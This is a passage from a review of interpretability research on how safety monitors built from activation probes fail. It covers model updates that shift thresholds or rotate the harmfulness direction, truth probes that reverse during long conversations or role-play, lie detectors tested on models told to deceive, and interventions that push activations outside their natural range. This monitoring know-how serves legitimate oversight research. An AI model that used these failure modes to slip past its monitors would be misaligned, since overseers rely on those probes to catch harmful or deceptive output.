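He also measured how far each update rotated the safety direction, which runs from the average activity for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones.

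| Successor | Rotation of the safety direction | Change in AUROC on XSTest | Change in AUROC on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 31–35° | −0.011 to +0.010 | −0.015 to +0.042 |
| Instruction-tuned | 17–34° | −0.006 to +0.027 | +0.011 to +0.053 |

The other prompts came mainly from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests and requests that only sound harmful. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC on XSTest. Directions unrelated to safety, such as the one between short and long prompts, rotated by similar amounts under distillation.

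A rotation of 30 degrees costs less than it may seem. Suppose that the scores of safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves of equal width, with their averages a distance of δ standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(δ/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. If the activity for each class forms a round cloud and the safety direction turns by an angle θ, the old probe keeps cos θ of the separation. At an AUROC of 0.93, δ is 2.09. After a turn of 30 degrees, δ falls to 1.81 and the AUROC to 0.90.

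Probes on the distilled models kept 88 to 98 percent of the available separation, more than the 82 to 86 percent predicted from the angles. Part of the rotation probably lay in the probe's null space, where it could not affect the score.

The classes had also become easier to separate in the successor models, which hid part of the old probe's drop in performance. For Llama-3.1-8B, the old probe's AUROC fell by only 0.011, from 0.908 on the base model to 0.897 on the distilled one. But a probe fitted directly to the distilled model reached 0.930, which is 0.033 higher than the old probe.

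These figures do not establish that the probes work equally well after an update. The eight data splits overlap, and even Tsatsos's intervals, which he considers too narrow, include a loss of 0.045 for one of the distilled models. He did not measure the models' behaviour, so he cannot say whether the successors performed any task as well as their base models.

It is also unclear how far the probes detect harmfulness itself. On XSTest, they did much better than a classifier given only the prompt text, whose AUROC was 0.728. On OR-Bench, the base-model probes had AUROCs from 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. The probes seem to respond partly to the appearance of harm. If successors represent alarming wording in much the same way as their base models, a probe that relies on such wording could transfer well without detecting harmfulness.

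### Why the results differ

The amount of training does not explain why probes kept working in one study and failed in another. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) followed Duan's set-up with two Qwen2.5 models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models to refuse unsafe requests, using only 256 or 512 examples. The AUROC of frozen probes on XSTest fell by 0.048 to 0.098, far more than Tsatsos found after distillation on 800,000 examples. Quantisation alone lowered AUROC by at most 0.036 on the smaller model and 0.003 on the larger one.

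The choice of property explains part of the disagreement. Tsatsos used the same prompts that Duan used for the most stable of the four properties, where the median loss was only 0.005. The two studies barely differ on that property. But Bakker and Louizos also used these prompts and found large losses, so other factors must matter.

The choice of layer is probably one of them. Tsatsos chose the layer that best separated the two classes in the training data, while Duan and Bakker and Louizos combined results from six fixed layers. Shire and Kim (2026) compared layers directly in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, applying probes for harmful requests to successive public releases of language models. In the layer they had selected before the update, the AUROC changed by at most 0.006 across 18 cases, but in other layers it fell by up to 0.106.

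Where the probe reads in the prompt may also matter. Duan read the last token of a prompt in chat format, Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of plain text, and Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt. When Shire and Kim instead read the last position of the chat format, the AUROC fell by 0.048 in a case where it had previously risen slightly. They also selected a new layer, so the position may not account for the whole difference.

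The model family is a less likely explanation, because Qwen2.5 models appear on both sides of the disagreement. The metric does not explain the difference, because all these comparisons use AUROC. Size may contribute, since the smaller model in Bakker and Louizos's experiment usually lost more AUROC.

The collapse to near chance in Dingeto's experiments is probably a separate matter, because those models were small and still in training. The other studies updated models that had already done most of their learning.

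| Study | Update | Effect on frozen probes | Model's own task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* | LoRA and QLoRA | Median AUROC loss of 0.037 to 0.057 | Not measured |
| Dingeto | Continued training | Near chance | Not given for this result |
| Tsatsos | Distillation and instruction tuning | AUROC change of −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest | Not measured |
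| Shire and Kim | Public releases | AUROC change of at most 0.006 | Not reported for these updates |
| Bakker and Louizos | LoRA and QLoRA | AUROC loss of 0.048 to 0.098 on XSTest | Not reported for these updates |

None of the five studies applies the same probes to the same layers of both lightly fine-tuned and distilled versions of one base model. Such a comparison would separate the effect of the update from the effect of the method.

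All five are preprints, and only some of their results have independent support. Bakker and Louizos reproduced Duan's contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning, though only for Qwen2.5 models and one set of prompts. Dingeto and Duan both found that an affine map restores old probes. No one has yet replicated the finding that rotation accounts for about half of the loss, or the comparison of angles with AUROC in distilled models.

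### Rankings and thresholds

A monitor needs a threshold as well as a good ranking, and AUROC measures only the ranking. Suppose two harmless prompts score −1 and 0, two harmful prompts score 2 and 3, and the monitor flags any score of 1 or more.

| Change to every score | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | AUROC | Prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0 | 2, 3 | 1 | Both harmful ones |
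| Subtract 3 | −4, −3 | −1, 0 | 1 | None |
| Add 3 | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 1 | All four |

If an update displaces the activity for every prompt by the same vector d, every probe score changes by w·d, where w is the probe's weight vector. The probe still ranks the prompts perfectly, but if the threshold stays fixed, the monitor misses everything when the scores fall far enough and blocks every prompt when they rise far enough.

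Shire and Kim looked for such failures in real updates. For each probe, they set the threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts before the update, then applied the same probe and threshold after it. The share of harmless prompts flagged rose most between the base version of Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version, from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, while the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. The share of harmful prompts detected also rose, from 40 to 79 percent, because almost all scores had moved up.

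The opposite happened between two later releases of the same model, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 and v0.2. On v0.2, the monitor flagged very few harmless prompts, but it caught only 37 percent of harmful ones, down from 74 percent. The AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.973. Duan counts a probe as stale if its AUROC falls by 0.05 or ends below 0.70, and none of the 18 cases met either criterion.

In the first group of nine cases, mostly updates from base to instruction-tuned models, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in eight. In the second group, mostly updates to models that already followed instructions, the share at least doubled in two cases and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also presented the prompts differently in the two groups, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

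A strict threshold is sensitive to shifts in the scores because it lies far out in the tail of the harmless scores. If these scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1 percent of harmless prompts is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. If every score rises by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 above the new average, and the monitor flags 9.2 percent of harmless prompts. If the spread also grows by 30 percent, it flags about 15 percent. With a 5 percent threshold, the same shift without the extra spread raises the share to 26 percent, a fivefold increase rather than a ninefold one.

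Shire and Kim tested whether changes in the scores' average and spread account for changes in the rate at which scores cross the threshold. They shifted and stretched each set of old scores to match the new average and spread, then counted how many crossed the threshold. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 57 of 63 cases, including 17 of the 22 in which the rate had clearly moved. Shifting the average alone was enough in only nine of those 22.

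In a smaller experiment, Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B separately on general instructions and on two sets of safety data. The safety data moved the probe's false-positive rate much further from its target than the general instructions did, apparently because it shifted the model's representations more along the probe's weights. One of the safety sets overlapped with the test prompts, but the other did not and gave a similar result. They ran only one training run for each dataset and training length, so chance differences between runs could affect the size of the difference.

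Overall similarity between the old and new activity gave no better warning than AUROC. Linear CKA between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B was at least 0.993 in every layer tested, yet the monitor flagged about three times as many harmless prompts after the update.

Tsatsos's results show the same problem, even though AUROC stayed stable. At the default threshold of zero, the base-model probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the OR-Bench prompts that were harmless but sounded dangerous. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68 percent. Even on a single model, a threshold that caught 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

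### Repairing a probe

The available repairs differ in the data they need and in what they restore.

| Repair | Data needed after the update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Stored harmless prompts, run through the new model | Restores the false-positive rate |
| Refitting | Labelled prompts, run through the new model | Recovers most of the lost AUROC if the property is still linearly readable |
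| Affine realignment | Unlabelled prompts, with activity from both the old and new models | Restores AUROC, but often not the false-positive rate |
| Anchor-based coordinates | A fixed set of unlabelled prompts, run through the new model | Reduces the loss of AUROC in the updates tested |

Of these repairs, setting a new threshold takes the least work. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and set the threshold at the score that 1 percent of them reached. In the nine cases of the first group, this returned the average false-positive rate to within 2 percent of its target. A new threshold does not help the monitor rank harmful prompts above harmless ones if the update has made that ranking worse. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, detection was 40 percent before the update and 35 percent after the repair. The stored prompts also have to resemble the harmless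 prompts that the monitor receives in use.

The same prompts can show whether a repair is needed. Shire and Kim estimated the new false-positive rate by comparing the average and spread of the prompts' scores before and after the update. Across many layers, this check caught 92 percent of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and gave a false alarm in 10 percent of the rest. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria caught only 2 percent of the same cases.

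Refitting means training a new probe, which requires labelled examples of both classes. If the probe detects a property of the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful, the old labels remain valid and only the model's activations have to be recorded again. If it predicts the model's own behaviour, such as whether the model will answer correctly, further training may have changed the labels too.

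Affine realignment uses paired activity from the old and new models instead of labels. The researcher runs the same prompts through both models and fits the map described above, which then works for every probe in that layer. This requires the old model or a stored copy of its activity. In Duan's tests, realignment repaired all 111 probes that needed it. The criterion for success was lenient, requiring recovery of only half the lost AUROC, but typical results were much better. Probes for personal information returned to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes worse, so the repair depended on the correct pairing.

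Even when realignment restores a probe's ranking of examples, the probe still needs a suitable threshold. Shire and Kim tested realignment in 27 cases, nine of them from their own fine-tuning runs. With an affine-type map fitted by regression, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a map restricted to rotations and reflections, it was off by that much in 13. The regression map may have done worse because regression tends to shrink the spread of its predictions, which changes how many scores fall in the tail. A fixed map may also fail if the meaning of a direction changes within a conversation.

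Anchor-based coordinates require preparation before the update. Bakker and Louizos choose a few hundred prompts as anchors and describe every other input by the angles between its activity and that of each anchor,

r_i(x) = arccos( h(x)·h(a_i) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(a_i)‖) ),

where a_i is the i-th anchor. They fit the probe to these angles instead of to the activity itself. In the two-unit network, the angle between A at (3, 1) and B at (0, 2) is 72 degrees. If both turn by 90 degrees, to (−1, 3) and (−2, 0), the angle stays the same, so a probe fitted to it still works. If the first unit doubles instead, A moves to (6, 1) while B stays at (0, 2), and the angle grows to 81 degrees. The method therefore removes the effect of rotations and uniform rescaling, but not of every affine change.

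In a fine-tuning experiment, probes that combined anchor angles with activity from six layers lost 0.001 to 0.042 AUROC, compared with 0.048 to 0.098 for ordinary probes. Anchor-based probes that used one layer at a time lost less than ordinary probes on the smaller model but usually lost more on the larger one. The improvement may therefore come partly from combining layers.

The number of angles depends only on the number of anchors, so the same probe can also work on an unrelated model with layers of a different size. When Bakker and Louizos moved probes for unsafe answers between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, ordinary probes had an average AUROC of 0.497, no better than guessing. Anchor-based probes scored 0.82 to 0.90 in three of four tests and 0.43 in the fourth.

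Transferring a probe to a new model can fail even when that model contains the information the probe was fitted to detect. Bakker and Louizos fitted anchor-based probes on several models to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the probe their selection method ranked best had an AUROC of only 0.524. A probe fitted directly to GPT-OSS-20B reached 0.787, but fitting it required labelled solutions from that model.

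## Language models during a conversation: when the meaning of a direction reverses

Further training can make a language model's probes unreliable because it changes the weights. A model's activity can also change while its weights stay fixed, because the representation of each word depends on the text before it. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects a probe for true answers during a conversation. The main model was Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters. After some conversations, the probe scored false answers higher than true ones.

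### Fitting a factuality direction

The researchers first collected generic yes/no questions whose answers should not depend on the conversation, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. "Yes" was the right answer to half of them, so a probe could not do well just by recognising the word "Yes". They then presented each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as if the model had already answered, and recorded the residual stream at the answer word. This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not have chosen.

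On 90 percent of the questions, they fitted a logistic regression, a linear probe whose score φ is positive for answers it classifies as true. The probe's weights define the factuality direction. To summarise how well the probe separates true from false answers, they calculated a margin,

margin = Σ [φ(q_i, a_i⁺) − φ(q_i, a_i⁻)],

where a_i⁺ is the true answer to question q_i and a_i⁻ is the false one. Suppose that the true answers to two questions score 3 and 2, and the false answers score −1 and −2. The margin is 4 + 4 = 8. If a conversation changes the true answers' scores to −1 and 0 and the false answers' scores to 2 and 1, the margin becomes −3 − 1 = −4, and the probe ranks both pairs the wrong way round.

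Like the AUROC, the margin does not change when all the scores shift by the same amount. In one of the conversations, the scores shifted this way and their ranking also reversed, so the margin understates how inaccurate a monitor with a fixed threshold would be.

### Opposite day

In the first test, the user announces that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of each real answer. Two example questions with wrong answers follow. After the announcement, the probe separated true from false answers much less well, and after the examples it ranked false answers above true ones. A probe for ethical answers also reversed.

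Lampinen and colleagues suspected their probe did not measure factuality. Developers train models to answer truthfully, so in ordinary use the true answer is also the one the model is expected to give. A probe fitted only to ordinary examples could follow either property. Suppose one coordinate, t, is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and another, e, is 1 for the expected answer and −1 for the unexpected one.

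| Answer | t | e | Probe that computes 2t | Probe that computes 2e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, ordinary context | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| False, ordinary context | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| True, opposite day | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| False, opposite day | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

The two probes agree on every ordinary example and disagree on every opposite-day example. The researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set, labelled by what is actually true. A probe that follows the expected answer gets these new examples wrong, so the regression has to find a direction that works in both contexts. The researchers used the resulting probe in their main experiments.

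### Two conversations

They next replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, an existing conversation from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, which a language model wrote for the experiment, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The researchers added the second partly because its questions have less ambiguous answers than a question such as "Do you experience qualia?", where they count "No" as factual. (Qualia are subjective experiences.)

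The probe was applied to test questions inserted at several points in each conversation. The margin stayed roughly the same throughout for generic questions, but in both cases it fell below zero for questions on the conversation's own topic. Fitting the probe with opposite-day examples had therefore not made it work in every context. Probes fitted without those examples gave similar results.

The model's answers changed as well. Guessing would give 50 percent in this table, which shows how often Gemma answered correctly:

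| Questions | No earlier context | After opposite-day exchange | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | Not reported | 0% |

These reversals are not representational drift, because drift requires stable performance and the model's answers became wrong on the questions where the code reversed. On general facts, both the margin and the answers changed little. The model's input also differed, because it included the conversation as well as the question. The weights were fixed, so the model computed the same function of its whole input throughout.

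An operator who uses such a probe as a monitor might check it during a conversation by inserting a few questions with known answers. If those questions were about general science, the probe would appear to work well even while it misclassified everything said about chakras. Accuracy on questions about the model's identity was between that of the other two groups, and dropped to 63.3 percent after the conversation in which the assistant had called itself a god.

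The generic questions may look more stable than they are because the researchers chose the layer partly by how well the probe handled held-out generic questions after the conversations. But generic questions kept a higher margin than topic questions in every layer from about layer 24 onward, where factuality first became reliably readable, so the pattern does not depend on the chosen layer.

### Which contexts reverse the code

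Gemma had not generated its side of either conversation, so Lampinen and colleagues repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma generating its own replies. They kept the user's messages as close to the original as those replies allowed. The probe's ranking of the topic answers reversed again, so the effect does not depend on whether the model generated its replies or was given them.

The meaning of a direction can also reverse repeatedly. In a scripted argument, two copies of a language model debated whether they were conscious, one for and one against. When Gemma read the script, after the first few turns the margin for consciousness questions swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing.

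A correction at the end of a conversation undid part of the change. The researchers extended the chakra conversation with a message that told the model it was under evaluation and asked it to review its earlier replies, followed by a scripted response in which the assistant criticised them. The margin for chakra questions rose considerably but stayed below zero. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly fell, while accuracy on them stayed about the same, at 94.8 percent. This minor result is the study's closest example of internal representations changing without a change in performance.

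Stories had much less effect than conversations. When the assistant wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun at the user's request, the margin for questions about the story hardly changed. A story in which a language model with the same name as the model under test becomes conscious caused a somewhat larger shift. The researchers conclude that the model adapts more when the text presents it as having taken a position than when the text is openly fiction. The comparison used only two stories and a few conversations, so differences in length or content could also explain some of the gap.

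Larger models changed more. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change on the topic questions. This may reflect how well each model follows a long conversation rather than its size. Outside the Gemma family, the researchers could repeat only the opposite-day test, which gave similar but noisier results on Qwen3 14B. With no earlier context, that model answered only 52.2 percent of the consciousness questions correctly, so its internal representation had no reliable starting point from which to reverse.

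They also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, which finds a direction without labels by looking for consistent signals across the "Yes" and "No" versions of each question. They kept the 70 runs out of 100 that classified at least 90 percent of generic questions correctly in an empty context. After the conversations, these probes often did worse than chance on the topic questions, and often on the generic ones too. Fitting a probe without labels did not avoid the problem and may have made it worse.

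### Role-play or changed belief

Lampinen and colleagues favour the reading that Gemma's representations follow the role it is currently playing, rather than that it came to believe what it had said about chakras. The strongest support comes from the scripted argument, where the margin reversed each time the speaker changed. A lasting change in what the model knows should not reverse so easily. The partial recovery after the correction and the weak effect of stories also support this reading.

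Even with the opposite-day examples in its training data, a probe could learn what the speaker seems to believe instead of what is true. A speaker on opposite day knows the truth and deliberately says something else, so apparent belief and truth match in all the training examples, and the probe would make no mistakes in training. It would reverse during the chakra conversation, where the assistant speaks as someone who sincerely believes the false claims.

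Other probes fail in a similar way. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) applied eight existing probes for truth, deception or lying to models that played characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, especially when the context contained the character's earlier replies as well as its description. A new probe in the same study did separate true from false statements under role-play. If that result holds up, a model's activity can still contain information about what is true even when a particular direction no longer tracks it correctly.

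Playing a character does not always reverse a truth probe's scores, however. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B as it played ten historical figures and five typical people from past eras. For each, the study compared false statements that the person would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. For Darwin, the first group included the claim that light travels through a luminiferous aether. When prompted to play a character, the model did so convincingly, and the probe scored the believed falsehoods higher than the rejected ones. But the shift was small, and the probe still did not classify the believed falsehoods as true.

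Several differences between the two studies could explain this. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly described a character, whereas in the chakra conversation the assistant endorsed the claims under test. They also fitted their probe to plain statements and read it at the end of a statement, not at a "Yes" or "No". They usually placed the statement in the user's message, but moving it into the model's own reply gave similar results, so placement alone is unlikely to be the reason.

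Sturgeon and colleagues also tested belief through behaviour. They made the model assert a false claim, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Even after fine-tuning on a character's answers, Llama defended only 14 percent of the false claims that the character would have believed. It often withdrew the claim while staying in character. Another version was trained to produce emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. That version defended 56 percent of its false claims, and the claims that shifted most towards the truth side of the probe denied or endorsed historical atrocities.

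Applying the same challenge after the chakra conversation would help show whether the model was playing a role or had something more like a belief. If it was only playing a role, it should give up the false claims easily and stop using them in later reasoning. The correction experiment doesn't settle this, because the assistant's self-criticism came from a prepared script, not from Gemma.

### Reversals between layers

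The reversals described so far develop from one turn to the next, but a similar one can occur between layers as a model processes a single prompt. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction, they calculated a factuality direction in every layer, pointing from the average activity for false statements to the average for true ones.

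Once factuality became readable, the two directions were nearly parallel. From around layer 9 they diverged, becoming perpendicular and then almost opposite. The pattern held for many of the 156 wordings of the instruction to lie. It also appeared when the model was told to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and when it had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's point of view. The last result suggests that the reversal is not specific to dishonesty.

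A probe fitted to honest answers would therefore give correct readings on lies in the middle layers and reversed ones in the late layers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) finds this pattern in a game where a model either helped or deceived another player, and concludes that a probe score below chance does not by itself show that the model no longer represents the truth. It recommends testing a frozen probe alongside refitted ones.

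A refitted probe may learn the model's coming answer instead of the truth. Yang and colleagues kept only the trials in which the model did as instructed, so every true statement in the lying condition led to the answer "False". A late layer that represented only the coming answer would produce the same reversal. Because the labels for the truth and for the answer are exact opposites in these trials, a new probe could have learned either one. The chakra questions have the same problem, because Gemma got all of them wrong after the conversation. Examples from a mixed set of contexts, in which the model sometimes answers truthfully and sometimes does not, would separate the truth from the answer.

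In Gemma, Lampinen and colleagues found no middle layers where the probe still read the topic questions correctly. Its ranking was wrong from the first layers where factuality was readable. They measured activity at an answer already in the text, so they may have missed an earlier stage.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that cause the lie. They replaced the activity of selected attention heads in an honest run with the average from lying runs. Doing this to a handful of heads in the middle layers changed both the answer and the factuality direction, while doing it to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect on either. They infer that the rotation and the behaviour have a common cause, and do not claim that the rotation makes the model lie.

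### Steering with a reversed effect

Researchers use directions to control models as well as to read them. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the model's activity during a run and observe how the output changes. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new direction to steer with, one that distinguished questions whose correct answer is "Yes" from those whose correct answer is "No". They fitted it at the last position before the answer, where changing the activity can still affect what the model answers.

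With no earlier context, pushing Gemma's activity along this direction made it more likely to answer "Yes" to chakra questions. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer "No". For consciousness questions, the push had a similar effect before and after the conversation. An intervention that passes its tests in one long conversation may therefore have the opposite effect in another.

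Such a reversal can happen with fixed weights because the layers after the push are nonlinear. Suppose a later layer computes c·s, where s is the position along the steered direction and c depends on the conversation. Adding 1 to s raises the output by 1 when c is 1 and lowers it by 1 when c is −1. More generally, a small push d changes the output by approximately J(h)d, where the matrix J(h) contains the slopes of the output at the current activity h. J is the same for every h in a linear readout, but in a language model it varies with context, and so does the set of directions that have no effect on the output.

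The steering result does little to explain the reversals in the factuality probe. That probe reads the activity at an answer already in the text, so it cannot show that the representation produced the answer. The steering experiment used a different direction at an earlier position. The researchers acknowledge that asking a test question may change the role the model is playing, and that they have not identified the mechanism behind the reversals.

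### New relations learned from context

Context can also reorganise a code in a way that improves performance. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed familiar words such as "apple" and "sand" at random on a grid or ring, then gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words generated by moving between neighbours. The model had to continue the list with a neighbour of the last word. It could not have learned the arrangement in training, so it had to infer the arrangement from the list.

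To compare the representations with the arrangement, they averaged the activity for each word over its recent occurrences and calculated the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖²,

where the sum runs over neighbouring words i and j. Suppose that "apple" is next to "sand", and "sand" is next to "math", and that a single unit represents the three words as 0, 4 and 1. The energy is 16 + 9 = 25. If the activities change to 0, 1 and 2, it falls to 2. It would also be zero if all words had the same representation, so a low energy is informative only if the words remain distinct, as they did here.

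As the list grew, the energy fell, and the two main directions of variation came to form a map of the grid or ring. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides in layer 26, matching their positions in the ring.

The model already represents the days of the week as a ring in calendar order. When Park and colleagues arranged the days on a new ring in a different order, the calendar ring stayed in the two directions with the most variation, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model nevertheless followed the new order in its answers. A probe for calendar order that used only the first two directions would have kept working, and a researcher who plotted only those two would have missed the structure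 that the task required. In the chakra conversation, by contrast, the change appeared along the direction that the probe was reading.

### Sparse autoencoders and features with one meaning

Changing codes also cause trouble for sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break activity down into interpretable parts without choosing a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activity vector x_t, at word t, as Dz_t. The columns of D are a large dictionary of directions, called features, and z_t lists how strongly each one is active. Training minimises

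Σ_t [‖x_t − Dz_t‖² + λR(z_t)],

where R penalises having many active features. Researchers then label each feature by looking at texts that activate it strongly.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priors in Time* that this objective applies its penalty to each word separately, so it in effect assumes that the features active at one word are independent of those active at earlier words. The objective also assumes that the number of features needed to describe a word follows the same distribution throughout a text. Neither assumption held in the two language models they examined. Representations varied in more dimensions as the text went on, and up to 80 percent of the variation in a word's activity could be predicted from the preceding 500 tokens.

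Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits the activity into a part it can predict from the context and a new part, and requires only the new part to be sparse. They compared the methods on the grid task of Park and colleagues, using the smaller model Gemma-2-2B. The features of ordinary sparse autoencoders reproduced the grid only partly, while the predictable part showed it clearly. When they replaced the last word's predictable part with another word's, the model's predictions changed as the grid implied for four of the nine words tested, and none of the other methods' codes allowed such a change.

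This difference did not show up in the usual measure of quality, normalised reconstruction error, which was 0.139 on web text for both the best ordinary sparse autoencoder and the new method. The new method worked best in the middle layers, and its assumption that the new part is independent from word to word may also be wrong.

A feature would also mislead if its meaning changed partway through a text, and better predictions from context would not correct this. Lampinen and colleagues argue that people interpreting a feature usually assume that its meaning stays the same throughout. If researchers labeled a feature "true statement" using short texts and the model's code for truth later reversed, the feature would become active for false statements but keep its label. Temporal Feature Analysis uses the same fixed dictionary D for both parts of the activity, so it would not necessarily avoid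 this error. Neither study tested whether individual features reverse. A direct test would record which features respond to true and false answers about chakras before the conversation, then check whether the same features respond to the same answers after it.

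## Interventions by researchers: right answers from displaced activations

To test whether a network uses a property that a probe can read, researchers change the network's activations during a run and check whether the output changes as they predict. This causal intervention displaces the activations and can put the network in a state that no input produces. The network may then produce the predicted answer through a process it never uses on ordinary inputs.

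### Activation patching and distributed alignment search

Activation patching replaces activity in one run with activity from another. Suppose a researcher wants to know where a language model represents whether a subject is singular or plural:

1. Run the model on the source prompt, "The key near the cabinet", and record the activity in one layer at the word "key".
2. Run it on the target prompt, "The keys near the cabinet", but overwrite the activity at "keys" in that layer with the recorded activity.
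3. Let the later layers continue as usual, and check whether the next word changes from "are" to "is".

Overwriting the whole layer at that word also transfers everything else that differs between the prompts, so researchers often replace only a few directions. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds suitable directions by training. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, describe the procedure:

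1. Write down a simple algorithm for the task with a named variable, such as the number of the subject. Use it to work out what the answer should be if only that variable changed.
2. Rotate the activity h with a matrix Q and assign a few coordinates of Qh to the variable.
3. Replace those coordinates in the target with the source's, and rotate back. With D as a matrix that selects the coordinates and I as the identity matrix, the patched activity is

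ĥ = Qᵀ[(I − D)Qh_target + DQh_source].

4. Run the later layers from ĥ and adjust Q by gradient descent to make the required answer more likely. The model's own weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat the swap on new pairs of prompts. The share of required answers is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The training rewards only the required answer. Nothing in it keeps ĥ close to activity that the model produces by itself.

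### States that no input produces

Suppose the natural activity of two units always lies on a circle of radius r. The target state is (r, 0) and the source state is (0, r). Replacing the target's second coordinate with the source's gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41 percent further out than any natural state.

Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between states in a set always produces another state in the set only if the set contains every combination of its coordinates' values. If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. For a ball or a tilted box, some swaps produce states outside the set. Rotating the coordinates first, as DAS does, prevents this only if natural activity forms a box in some orientation.

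Grant and colleagues then measured the divergence, or departure from natural activity, that three common methods cause in Llama language models. The first, mean-difference patching, adds the difference between the average activity in two conditions. The second replaces the activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the third is a version of DAS. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must travel to form another, and subtracted the distance expected between natural samples. They found divergence with all three methods, even where the interventions produced the right answers. With mean-difference patching, divergence was visible even in the layer where it was smallest.

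### Displacements that leave the output alone

Divergence does not necessarily make an intervention misleading. Grant and colleagues extend the null space of a linear readout to any function ψ that turns activity into the output of interest. For a set X of natural states, the behavioural null space is

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}.

Two harmless displacements can add up to a harmful one, which cannot happen within the null space of a linear readout. If the input to a ReLU unit is always −1 on natural data, raising it by 0.6 leaves the unit's output at zero, but raising it by 0.6 twice switches the unit on.

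Divergence can also be harmless when two coordinates usually rise and fall together. Suppose natural states include (5, 2.5) and (1, 0.5), and later layers use only the sign of the second coordinate. Replacing the first state's 2.5 with the second state's 0.5 gives (5, 0.5), a combination that never occurs naturally, but the sign stays the same and so does the output. Grant and colleagues consider this harmless to a claim about which coordinates the network uses, though it would matter for a claim about how the network uses their exact values.

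How much room a language model leaves for such displacements was the subject of earlier experiments. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved the residual stream in a straight line from its state A on one prompt to its state B on another. They did this after the first layer, at the last token, and measured the change after the last layer,

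d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖,

where F stands for the remaining layers and α runs from 0 to 1. For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", the output hardly changed at first. It then jumped and was nearly constant again close to B. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions.

The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while untrained models changed almost evenly along the line. A path between dissimilar prompts appeared to cross only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of the network's internal gates changed sign along it.

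For similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was also nearly even. Janiak and colleagues take this as a sign that both prompts lie in the same region. But they divided each curve by its own final value, so the shape alone does not show that the total change was small.

A path towards another real state does not show how far a random displacement can go. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared random directions with directions that probably carry meaning. They rotated the residual stream in an early layer by an angle α without changing its length,

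h(α) = cos α · h + sin α · ‖h‖ · u,

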